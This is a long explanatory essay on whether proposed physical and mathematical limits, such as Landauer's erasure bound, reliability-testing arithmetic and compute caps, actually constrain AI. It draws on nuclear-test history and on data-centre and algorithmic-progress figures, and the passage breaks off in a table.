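# Proposed hard bounds for AI safety and whether they bind

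## What a hard bound is and how to test one

A hard bound is a limit that follows from stated premises by physics or mathematical proof. As long as the premises hold, no amount of skill, money or effort can exceed it. Light takes more than a second to reach the Moon, so a radio operator on Earth will wait more than two seconds for a reply from there, however good the equipment is.

AI safety researchers have proposed various limits of this kind. Some concern what a machine could ever do, such as the minimum energy that physics sets for erasing a bit of information. Others concern what people could ever prove or find out about a machine. Some writers use a limit to argue that AI cannot become dangerous in a particular way, while others use one to argue that nobody can make it safe.

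A bound can be true and still useless, because it *binds* only when it is low enough to rule out something that would otherwise be possible. For example, the speed of light is a hard bound on how fast a bicycle can go, but it doesn't bind because no bicycle could get close to that speed anyway.

Engineers value a limit derived from first principles because it covers cases nobody has tried. A record of safe operation is evidence about the conditions it comes from, and a new kind of device has no record. A derived limit still holds for a new design if its premises do, and anyone who knows the premises can tell which design changes would invalidate it.

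### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Edward Teller's calculations suggested that a fission bomb might heat the air enough to start runaway fusion, in which light atomic nuclei merge and release energy. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts that he took the worry to Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division. They could not safely settle the question by experiment, because an experiment that confirmed the danger would also cause the disaster.

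In August 1946, a year after the first bombs, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in a Los Alamos report. A nuclear fire spreads through air only if each newly heated region gains more energy from reactions than it loses, so they compared the rates of gain and loss across a range of temperatures.

The reaction to fear was nitrogen with nitrogen, because air is mostly nitrogen and nitrogen nuclei are less stable than those of oxygen or argon. Nobody had measured how readily this reaction happens, and the three physicists chose to exaggerate the danger wherever they lacked knowledge. They assumed that any two nitrogen nuclei that touch will react, which gives each nucleus a target area of about 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). Experiments with neutrons on nitrogen had given a small fraction of that. They also assumed that every reaction releases 17.7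 million electronvolts (MeV), the most that any of the likely reactions could yield, and that all of this energy stays where it appears. With about 4 × 10¹⁹ nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, the energy gain is roughly 420,000 × √T MeV per second for each nucleus, where T is the temperature, also in MeV.

The loss comes from the electrons, which gain energy in collisions with hot nuclei and radiate when nuclei deflect them. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes.

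On these assumptions the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The report called the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor", and the authors were uneasy that it shrinks as the air gets hotter, to about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV, which is over a hundred billion degrees. That margin is thin, but the calculation had already exaggerated the gain. The report's summary, most of which is reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, adds that such temperatures would take bombs far larger than any then under consideration. A fireball that large also loses energy faster, because the radiation collides with hot electrons on its way out and carries off more of their energy.

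The physicists still did not claim certainty. They called it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but said a more complicated kind of burning might sustain itself. They asked for more work because the argument was complex and its experimental basis was poor. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore laboratory calculated the conditions under which the oceans could burn. Seawater would need about twenty times its actual share of deuterium (heavy hydrogen), and it would take a 20-million-megaton bomb to start the reaction.

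The 1946 calculation is strong because nearly every guess in it made ignition of the atmosphere seem more likely. Its conclusion that the atmosphere would not ignite could therefore be right even if many of its details were wrong.

### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a thermonuclear (fusion) device at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Scientists had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the actual yield was 15, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*.

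The usual explanation is that the designers relied on a false premise about the fuel. Lithium has two stable forms, lithium-6 and lithium-7, and the designers supposedly left out the contribution of lithium-7. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives this account as an example of good theory applied through too narrow a model.

That explanation now looks wrong. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, agree that knowledge of lithium-7 was crude. A paper published on the day of the test put one reaction by which it produces tritium, a fusion fuel, at about a seventh of the modern value. But when Los Alamos ran the problem on modern codes, it found that lithium-7 had added little to the yield, and Livermore scientists independently got similar results with their own codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other weakness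 in the calculation, perhaps in the equations for how the materials behave under pressure, and concede that the reason may never be fully understood. So some premise failed, in hard science with high stakes, and for decades most people thought it was a different one.

The designers had calculated both a likely yield and a maximum, and the actual yield stayed within the maximum. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history of the test for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, reports that the designers calculated the upper limit for safety planning, at the request of the scientists running the test, and thought the yield could be as large as 15 megatons. The task force used maximum yields to plan how to protect people and likely yields to plan how to protect equipment. William Ogle, who commanded its scientific group, used a private upper limit above 15 megatons, and his caution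 may have prevented deaths in the explosion itself.

Fallout nevertheless overexposed about 665 islanders to radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the high yield worsened the exposure but did not cause it, since a 7-megaton shot in the same series produced a cloud of about the same height and width. If they are right, a correct limit on the yield would not have protected anyone on those islands.

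### Why testing cannot take a bound's place

Running a system for a long time and counting its failures cannot replace a derivation when failures are rare, because the test would take too long. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), written at NASA, calculates the time needed for aircraft computers and similar systems. Suppose the requirement is at most one failure per billion hours. If failures arrive at a constant rate, a system that just meets the requirement runs for a billion hours on average before its first failure, or about 114,000 years on one unit. The paper's table uses a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission, and gives 1.14 million years on one unit or 114,000 years on ten.

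Even then, the tester has seen only one failure, which is weak evidence. If the test rejects a good system only 5% of the time, it will pass a system ten times worse than required more than half the time. To reduce both error rates to a few per cent, the tester must wait for three failures, which takes 342 years on the stricter target with 10,000 units running in parallel.

Butler and Finelli rule out two obvious shortcuts. The first is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to below 0.001 after the sixth. Extending that trend to the required level, they found that the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. The second shortcut is to have several teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and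 fail independently, two or more fail together about three times in a trillion. But nobody can check for independence at such low rates, and it doesn't hold where failures are common enough to measure. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran each on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

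One part of this carries over badly to AI. Butler and Finelli assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten units, whereas a company can run a million copies of a language model and collect a billion hours in six weeks. But those hours count only if they resemble later use, which is doubtful once users look for inputs that make the system fail. Somebody also has to recognise each failure. And where a single failure would be a catastrophe, testing in real conditions would reveal it only after the harm was done.

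In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler call for mathematical validation of life-critical computers and warn that it is tractable only if engineers design the system to suit it. An AI model's internal workings come from training, and no engineer designs them in advance with a proof in mind.

### Ceilings, assurance limits and soft limits

The ignition calculation and the testing arithmetic limit different things. Konopinski and his colleagues bounded what a bomb can do to the air. A limit on what an AI system can do is the same kind of bound, a *capability ceiling*. Butler and Finelli bounded what people can learn about a program by running it, which is an *assurance limit*. An assurance limit does not restrain the program, which may fail once in a trillion hours or within a week. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood similarly concludes that the reliability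 anyone can claim for software with scientific justification is relatively modest.

If nobody can prove that a system is safe, it does not follow that the system is dangerous, and it certainly does not follow that it is weak, though people draw both conclusions.

A *soft limit* is an observed regularity or a current shortage that effort, money or a new method can change. For example, planners of the Castle nuclear tests doubted that even the B-36, the largest bomber ever in service, could lift the devices off the runway at Eniwetok. This was one reason to fire them from the ground and from barges. Two years later, as Kunkle and Ristvet note, the United States dropped a megaton-yield bomb from an aircraft for the first time. A shortage of chips or electricity may constrain AI just as firmly for a while. Anyone who relies on a soft limit for safety has to say how long it will last, which is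 unnecessary for a hard bound whose premises hold.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A derivation gives the probability of harm on the condition that the derivation is sound. Ord and colleagues turn this into a formula. Let X be the harm and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given". A safety argument supplies only P(X | A). Even if it shows that the harm is impossible given A, so that P(X | A) is zero, P(X) can still be well above zero because the harm could happen if A is false.

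Suppose a theorem puts the risk from an AI system at one in a billion. Suppose there is a 1% chance that its premise fails for the real system, and a 10% chance of harm if it does. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

The risk is about one in a thousand, a million times the theorem's figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, which covers the case where a premise fails. Halving the chance of a failed premise would therefore halve the risk, whereas tightening the theorem's figure from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁵ would have no noticeable effect.

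The 1% and the 10% are illustrations, and for most real systems nobody has good values for either. Ord and colleagues use lower numbers in their first example, one in a thousand for each, and a reported risk of one in a billion still becomes just over one in a million. They also cite research on retractions in biomedicine, which suggests that between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. Bringing the total back near 10⁻⁹ would require, say, a one-in-a-million chance of a failed premise and a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm if it fails, a combination that would be hard to defend.

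One analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, put the risk of a planet-destroying accident below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. The argument took about thirty steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of containing an error, the whole argument had about a 0.3% chance of being unsound, which is far larger than the risk it was meant to establish. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis for the later Large Hadron Collider, spoke in a talk of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough for a number that small to mean much as an overall probability.

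If an argument for a middling probability is flawed, it could as easily have overstated the risk as understated it. But when the claimed risk is one in a billion, the true risk could be much higher and only very slightly lower.

A second argument that does not share the first one's premises shrinks the unsound portion in the formula. The collider physicists built their case this way. They argued first that any microscopic black holes would evaporate. In case that was wrong, they argued that black holes that did not evaporate would be unlikely to shed their electric charge. In case that was wrong too, they argued that black holes that lasted, lost their charge and could swallow the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

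### What a neural network does

Nearly all the systems now in dispute are neural networks, which are large arithmetical procedures whose behaviour depends on stored numbers called *weights*, often many billions of them. Training adjusts the weights. Developers then normally freeze them and use the same weights for every user. A *forward pass* is one run from input to output. In a language model, the input is text, cut into *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and the output is a probability for every possible next token. Ordinary software picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw called *sampling*, adds it to the text and starts another forward pass. Developers also connect models to *tools*. When the text contains a command in the right format, such as a web search or a program to run, the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the text for the next pass.

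A theorem about "the network" may apply to a single forward pass, to a loop of many passes, or to the whole system, including its tools and stored files. A single pass does a fixed amount of arithmetic for an input of a given length, and a limit on it may not hold for the loop or the whole system.

### Three questions for any proposed limit

*Does the premise hold for the system as deployed?* Konopinski and his colleagues relied partly on the size of the bombs then under consideration, which later designers could increase, and partly on the way hot electrons radiate, which no designer could change. The premises of an AI bound also divide into those developers can change and those they can't. A proof that assumes fixed weights and no outside tools stops applying when a developer retrains the model or gives it a web browser.

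*Is the limit low enough to exclude the harm?* Answering this requires knowing both the limit and how much of the limited quantity the harm requires. Proponents of a bound often give only the limit. The limit must also be on the right quantity. The maximum yield of the Castle Bravo nuclear test, for example, was the wrong quantity for people living downwind, who were harmed by fallout rather than the blast.

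*Can anyone establish the premise without assuming the conclusion?* In the voting programs example, a two-line proof shows that independent failures lead to high reliability. But to show that the failures are independent, a tester must first show that joint failures are extremely rare, which is what the proof was supposed to establish. A bound of this sort is a *restated assumption*, because its premise already contains the safety or danger it is meant to prove. It may still be worth writing down, because it identifies exactly what engineers would have to establish by other means.

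## The thermodynamic limit on computation

Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, and ordinary computers erase information all the time. This physics is solid, but it doesn't by itself limit how much computation a given supply of energy allows, or how much intelligence that computation can produce. Each of those limits requires an additional premise from outside physics.

### The price of erasing a bit

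In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer tied a minimum release of heat to logical operations whose inputs cannot be recovered from their outputs, because different inputs lead to the same output. Erasing a bit is the simplest case. The machine sets the bit to 0 whatever it held before, and nothing in the memory then shows its earlier value. Landauer's result corrected the mathematician John von Neumann, who, according to Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, speculated in the 1950s that every logical operation must release a minimum amount of heat.

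Charles Bennett, in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, derives the cost from the fact that the laws of physics never merge two states of a closed system into one. If the memory goes from two possible states to one, its surroundings must gain possible states to make up for it. Entropy counts possible states on a logarithmic scale, S = k ln W, where W is the number of states and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Going from two states to one lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least that much. Surroundings at absolute temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q, and therefore

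Q ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, erasing a bit takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule allows at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. The minimum is lower for a colder computer, but pumping its heat out into a warm room takes at least as much energy as the cooling saves.

Some critics dispute the principle. Bennett thinks the best objection is John Earman and John Norton's, that the principle is not independent of the second law of thermodynamics. He largely agrees, and calls the principle in a sense a restatement of that law. This may make the principle less illuminating, but it makes the bound more secure, because beating the bound would also break the second law.

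### From erasures to AI arithmetic

The usual unit of AI computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) converts Landauer's limit into this unit. A FLOP on 8-bit numbers takes two numbers and outputs one, so it loses 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 erasures per FLOP to allow for intermediate steps. At 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule, the ceiling is therefore 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Current chips perform about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, which leaves room for a three-million-fold improvement, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude.

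Only the number of erasures per joule comes from physics. The figure of 10 erasures per FLOP is a rough estimate for a well-designed future chip. If the right number were 1,000, the gap would shrink to 4.5 orders of magnitude. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, warns that a FLOP at higher precision involves many bit operations, and treats comparisons between FLOPs and bit operations as only qualitative.

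Present efficiency is uncertain too, because it depends on numerical precision and how heavily the chip is used. According to Nvidia, its 2024 B200 chip performs at peak about 2 × 10¹³ operations per joule on 8-bit numbers and 4 × 10¹³ on 4-bit numbers. Its 2026 successor, the R200, peaks at only about 2.5 × 10¹³ on 4-bit numbers because it draws more power. Sharma uses 10¹² for real workloads, which also spend energy on moving data and cooling. Forethought's ceiling is 7.5 orders of magnitude higher than Sharma's figure.

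Chipmakers may stall long before they reach the thermodynamic limit. Forethought cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch that the current way of making chips has room for only about a 200-fold improvement. This is a soft limit because a different kind of chip could pass it.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to erasure, so it does not apply to a computer that erases nothing. An ordinary AND gate takes in two bits and puts out one, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. If the output is 0, any of three input pairs could have produced it, so the gate has lost information. The Toffoli gate avoids this loss. It takes in three bits and puts out three, leaving the first two unchanged and flipping the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Applying the gate again restores the original three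 bits. Lloyd shows how to build any logic circuit from gates of this kind.

A machine made of such gates gradually fills its memory with intermediate results, and erasing them would dissipate the energy that the gates save. *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (Bennett, 1973) shows how to clear them without that loss. The machine runs forwards while recording each step, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs backwards, undoing the record. At the end it holds only the input and the answer. This works because the input completely determines the record.

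Reversible computing could in principle cut the minimum energy needed to run a language model with 100 billion weights by a factor of more than 100 billion. Such a model performs roughly 200 billion FLOP for each token it writes, or about two trillion erasures at Forethought's rate. A reversible version of the same forward pass would leave behind only the text so far and one new token. If the model chooses from 100,000 possible tokens, the new one is about 17 bits, and even those require no erasure energy until somebody deletes the text.

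In one class of machines that Bennett describes, the heat per step approaches zero only as the machine runs ever more slowly. Hardware errors are a further difficulty, since correcting them discards information. Still, Bennett points out that cells appear to copy DNA into RNA by reactions that are reversible in practice as well as in principle. Landauer accepted the general conclusion, and his *Information Is Physical* states that there is no minimum amount of energy a computer must use per step.

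Landauer's limit is a hard bound on erasing information. It limits computing only if the hardware is irreversible, which designers can change. In *Zig Zag Path to Understanding*, Landauer (1994) wrote of the early estimates of physical limits in this field: "All of the first answers have been misleading."

### Limits on speed and memory

Other limits also apply to reversible machines, but they are much looser. Margolus and Levitin show in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* that a physical system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to reach a new distinguishable state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. It can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. E is the energy the machine contains, which it need not use up.

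Lloyd applied this to a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre. If all of its mass counts as usable energy, E = mc² gives 9 × 10¹⁶ joules and the limit is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the work among many parallel parts doesn't change the total. Such a machine, which Lloyd does not claim anyone will build, could hold about 10³¹ bits. Sharma puts all the world's AI computing in 2024 at between 2 × 10²¹ and 11 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. Even if one FLOP took a thousand of Lloyd's operations, his computer would exceed that total by more than 25 orders of magnitude.

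*Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* lowers Lloyd's limit by three orders of magnitude for parallel computation and nine for serial computation. Both limits still exceed 10⁴¹ operations per second.

Hans Bremermann had earlier proposed a limit on how fast matter can process or transmit bits. The limit equals the matter's energy divided by Planck's constant, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for a kilogram. Lloyd reports that the derivation has been criticised, partly for relying on a misreading of the uncertainty relation between energy and time. Jacob Bekenstein's bound limits storage to at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits in a sphere of radius R that contains energy E, where c is the speed of light. For one kilogram within a radius of ten centimetres, this is about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits.

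### Twenty watts

The human brain is good evidence that none of these limits is low enough to rule out dangerous abilities. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) puts the brain's power at about 20 watts. It is therefore physically possible for a device using that much power to think of anything a skilled and malicious person can. A one-gigawatt data centre draws as much power as 50 million brains.

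This argument doesn't depend on how much computation a brain performs, which nobody knows well. Sharma reports estimates from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations per second and uses 10¹⁶, without claiming that this much computing would reproduce a mind. At Forethought's ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would take a third of a milliwatt. The brain shows that physics allows human-level ability with a practical amount of energy, though it doesn't show whether or when engineers can match it with silicon.

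If the danger begins only far above human level, a limit on operations might bind, but no one knows how many operations such abilities require. The number also falls as software improves. Forethought estimates that better software could bring the same benefit as about 12 orders of magnitude more computing power.

The estimate starts from training. Forethought takes a human lifetime of learning to require 10²⁴ FLOP. It assumed that GPT-6, which did not exist at the time, would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train, based on the growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If a FLOP is as useful in the model as in the brain, the model would be learning 10⁵ times less efficiently than a person. Brains are probably not optimal learners either. People spend little of their lives on focused study, what they learn from could be much better, and evolution searches blindly. Forethought allows another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude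 for this, for a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

Forethought calls the piece a "rough research note" and has limited confidence in its methods and conclusions. The figure of 12 is a judgement about how much room remains, and is far less well established than kT ln 2. But the case against the energy limit doesn't depend on it, because even if software never improved again, Forethought's hardware estimate would still leave room for improvement by a factor of about three million.

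### From joules to intelligence

Some recent papers try to connect energy directly to intelligence. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, defines intelligence I as a weighted sum of a system's scores on a list of tasks. He then assumes that I is at most αN, where N is the number of irreversible operations the system performs and α is a constant, the intelligence gained per operation. Since N operations cost at least N × kT ln 2 joules,

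energy ≥ (kT ln 2 / α) × I

The algebra is correct, but Perrier gives no value for α, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure the value the inequality requires. Twenty watts can power at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second, and what people accomplish within that limit gives a lower bound on α. For the inequality to limit future machines, α must be the largest value that any software could ever reach, but observing existing systems can only raise the estimate.

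Perrier links intelligence to irreversible operations on the grounds that planning involves merging possible futures and overwriting memories. But Bennett's method applies to any deterministic computation, including planning. A reversible planner would get the same scores with far fewer erasures, so α could be very large and the minimum energy close to zero. Perrier acknowledges that his work assumes the link and that it is unclear how generally it holds.

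Takahashi and Hayashi define what they bound more carefully. One of their measures is the number of bits about its environment that a system learns and retains per joule. For a system that reuses its memory in repeated cycles, they derive a ceiling equal to Landauer's, 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule. They also prove that the ceiling disappears if the system receives blank memory from outside. A reversible circuit can copy any number of bits into a blank register and release arbitrarily little heat if it runs slowly enough, but this excludes the energy used to prepare the blank register.

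In their worked example, Takahashi and Hayashi compare two language models from the Pythia family, one with 410 million weights and one with a billion. The larger model needs about 0.45 fewer bits to encode each token of a test text, which saves 450 million bits over a billion tokens. They estimate that training it took 4.4 billion more joules, so the saving is about 0.1 bits per extra joule, more than 21 orders of magnitude below the ceiling. A test text twice as long would have doubled this figure. They stress that such numbers depend on conventions, and they describe the ceiling as a yardstick far beyond current hardware.

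The thermodynamic limit is also far beyond what a dangerous system would need. Sharma estimates the storage capacity of the human cortex at 10¹⁵ bytes. Writing that much information at the Landauer limit would take about 23 millionths of a joule.

The most ambitious attempt is by Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*. They ask whether an AI system that improves itself could reach infinite capability in a finite time, and aim to show when physical and engineering limits alone rule this out. In simplified form, their energy bound on the growth of capability I is

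dI/dt ≤ Φ(I) × σ × P / (kT ln 2)

P is the power that goes into useful computation, and P/(kT ln 2) is the largest number of bits this power can erase per second. The function Φ describes how the pace of improvement changes as the system becomes more capable. The constant σ is the most capability a system can gain per bit erased, and the paper gives no value for it.

If P is one gigawatt, the temperature is 300 kelvin and Φ equals 1, the machine can erase 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits per second. Its capability can then rise by at most 11 million units per year if σ is 10⁻³⁰, or about a thousandth of a unit if σ is 10⁻⁴⁰. There is no physical reason to prefer either value, so whether the bound excludes a dangerous rate of growth depends entirely on the choice of σ. As with Perrier's α, measurements of existing systems give only a minimum for σ. Treating σ as fixed also leaves out part of what is in dispute,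 because an AI system that finds better algorithms gains more capability from each bit it erases.

The theorem that Jafari and colleagues draw from the bound does not need a value for σ, but it excludes much less. Under the theorem, capability stays finite at every moment if power is limited and Φ grows no faster than roughly in proportion to I. This still allows exponential growth at any rate. If Φ grew as the square of I, the same inequality would allow capability to become infinite in a finite time on a constant supply of power. The limit on power therefore rules out a runaway only if we also assume that improvement does not feed on itself too strongly, and whether it does is most of what the theorem was supposed to settle.

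Their scale of capability also has a maximum. It measures how close a system's error on a fixed set of tests is to the lowest possible error, so it stops rising when the error reaches that minimum. Infinite capability is impossible on this scale no matter how much power is available, and a system could be extremely dangerous well before it reached the maximum.

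## Limits on power, chips and training compute

AI companies run short of electricity and chips long before they reach thermodynamic limits. These shortages might hold AI back. Governments could also do so deliberately by capping the computation that anyone may use to train a model, and a cap could stay in place after the shortages end.

### How scarce power and chips are

In November 2026 the largest AI data centre was the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 had about 946 megawatts and OpenAI's site at Abilene had about 824 megawatts. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch expects four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three is uncertain. Microsoft's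 Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to its *AI data centers*.

Data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of about 55 gigawatts. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects them to use 950 terawatt-hours by 2030, about 3% of world demand, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. Their demand rose by 17% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Demand from AI-focused data centres rose by 50% that year, according to Enlit, an energy trade outlet that covered the same analysis.

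Supply is lagging behind demand. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists bottlenecks in gas turbines, electrical transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory chips and advanced packaging (the step that joins processors and memory into one unit), and plots the delays on a scale that runs to six years. Because of these bottlenecks, the agency kept its main forecast for 2030 close to the one it made in 2025, despite a surge in investment.

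These limits are soft because more turbines and packaging lines can be built. Five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, with a further 75% increase planned for 2026. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* suggests that investment in relieving the bottlenecks could push demand above the agency's forecast after 2030. That forecast already allows for the shortages, and consumption still nearly doubles in five years. A fixed supply of electricity also supports more AI work each year, since the energy needed for a given task has recently fallen by at least a factor of ten annually.

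### A gigawatt site and a brain

Suppose a site supplies its chips with one gigawatt, which is 10⁹ joules per second, and the chips perform 10¹³ FLOP per joule, Forethought's round figure for current hardware. Then

10⁹ joules per second × 10¹³ FLOP per joule = 10²² FLOP per second

A common estimate for the human brain is 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the site would match about ten million brains.

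Both inputs are very uncertain. The usual unit for counting AI chips is the H100, an Nvidia processor. *Largest AI Data Center*, which carries Epoch's notes on its data, rates one H100 at about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 8-bit numbers. At that rate, 10²² FLOP per second would take five million H100s, and all the large data centres in Epoch's database together had the equivalent of only 5.2 million in March 2026. A single gigawatt site therefore probably falls well short of 10²², and Sharma's figure of 10¹² FLOP per joule for real workloads looks closer. Estimates for the brain go up to 10¹⁷ operations per second. With that estimate and Sharma's figure, the site matches ten thousand brains.

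Neither figure shows that the site could run even one human-level mind, because counting operations doesn't measure how well the software uses them. But a shortage of chips would prevent this only if AI software stayed at least ten thousand times less efficient than the brain.

### A proposed cap

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work towards superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that would cap training compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban all training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Governments would locate existing AI chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent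 of 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored sites.

Some existing models exceed the limit. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using such models but could not train new ones at that scale.

The limit on unmonitored chips makes secretly breaking the ban slow. Sixteen H100s running at half their rated speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, so they take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A gigawatt site performing 10²¹ FLOP per second would reach 10²⁴ in 17 minutes.

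*Taking control* (2023) also sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, but the bans compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) start anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Scher and colleagues picked a low number because, they concede, nobody knows how much training compute would produce a dangerous system.

A cap on training limits the operations used to produce a model's weights, but not how many copies of the finished model people run, how long each copy works on a problem or what tools it has. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because controls on the use of models would have to be more invasive. Two of the other proposals also cap computing speed, one at 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and the other at 10²⁰.

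No theorem links training compute to capability either. A cap on training compute is a rule that people have to enforce. The only hard bound supporting it is the number of operations a given set of chips can perform in a month.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Until about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, as on post-training, which refines the result. New ways of training models to reason then made post-training so effective that developers could get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch's illustration, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training achieves what previously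 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training.

GPT-5 was nevertheless clearly the better model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 benchmarks into a single scale, on which GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models had been gaining about 0.55 a year, so the gap is about a year of progress. If Epoch is right that GPT-5 used less training compute, a cap set between the two models would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5.

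Epoch's comparison leaves out the compute used for experiments. If that is included, GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Total compute may therefore track capability better than the compute used in a single training run, but a cap on individual runs doesn't limit the total. Training compute is still a reasonable guide to capability over several orders of magnitude, and in Ho and colleagues' data, capability rises roughly with the logarithm of training compute. It is a poor guide to which of two models is more capable when their training compute differs by less than a factor of ten.

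MIRI's draft covers post-training separately. *How to Catch a GPU* lists a ban on post-training above 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the limit on total training.

### How better algorithms erode a cap

Better algorithms and training data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If that compute falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years a fixed amount of compute C yields the same capability as C × rᵗ does today.

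The best-known estimate of r is 3, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers pre-training between 2012 and 2023. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the estimate's 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 64 when recalculated on newer data.

Ho and colleagues estimate 6. They used three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe at several sizes, to measure how much capability extra compute adds within a family. They attributed any improvement in the leading models that extra compute couldn't explain to better algorithms and data. The three families give estimates of 5, 4 and 20, and the range including statistical error is 1 to 50.

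MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest figure, 60× per year. For each of several capability levels, its author fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The 60× is an average of the slopes, weighted by the author's judgement, and the median is 16×. The author expects about 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

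The table shows the effect of each rate over five years. Its last two columns give the compute that would be needed by then to match what 10²⁴ FLOP achieves today, and how long one H100 running at half its rated speed would take to perform that computation.

| Gain per year | Source | Uncertainty | Five-year gain | Equivalent of 10²⁴ FLOP | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 1.5× to 64× | 243× | 4 × 10²¹ FLOP | 48 days |
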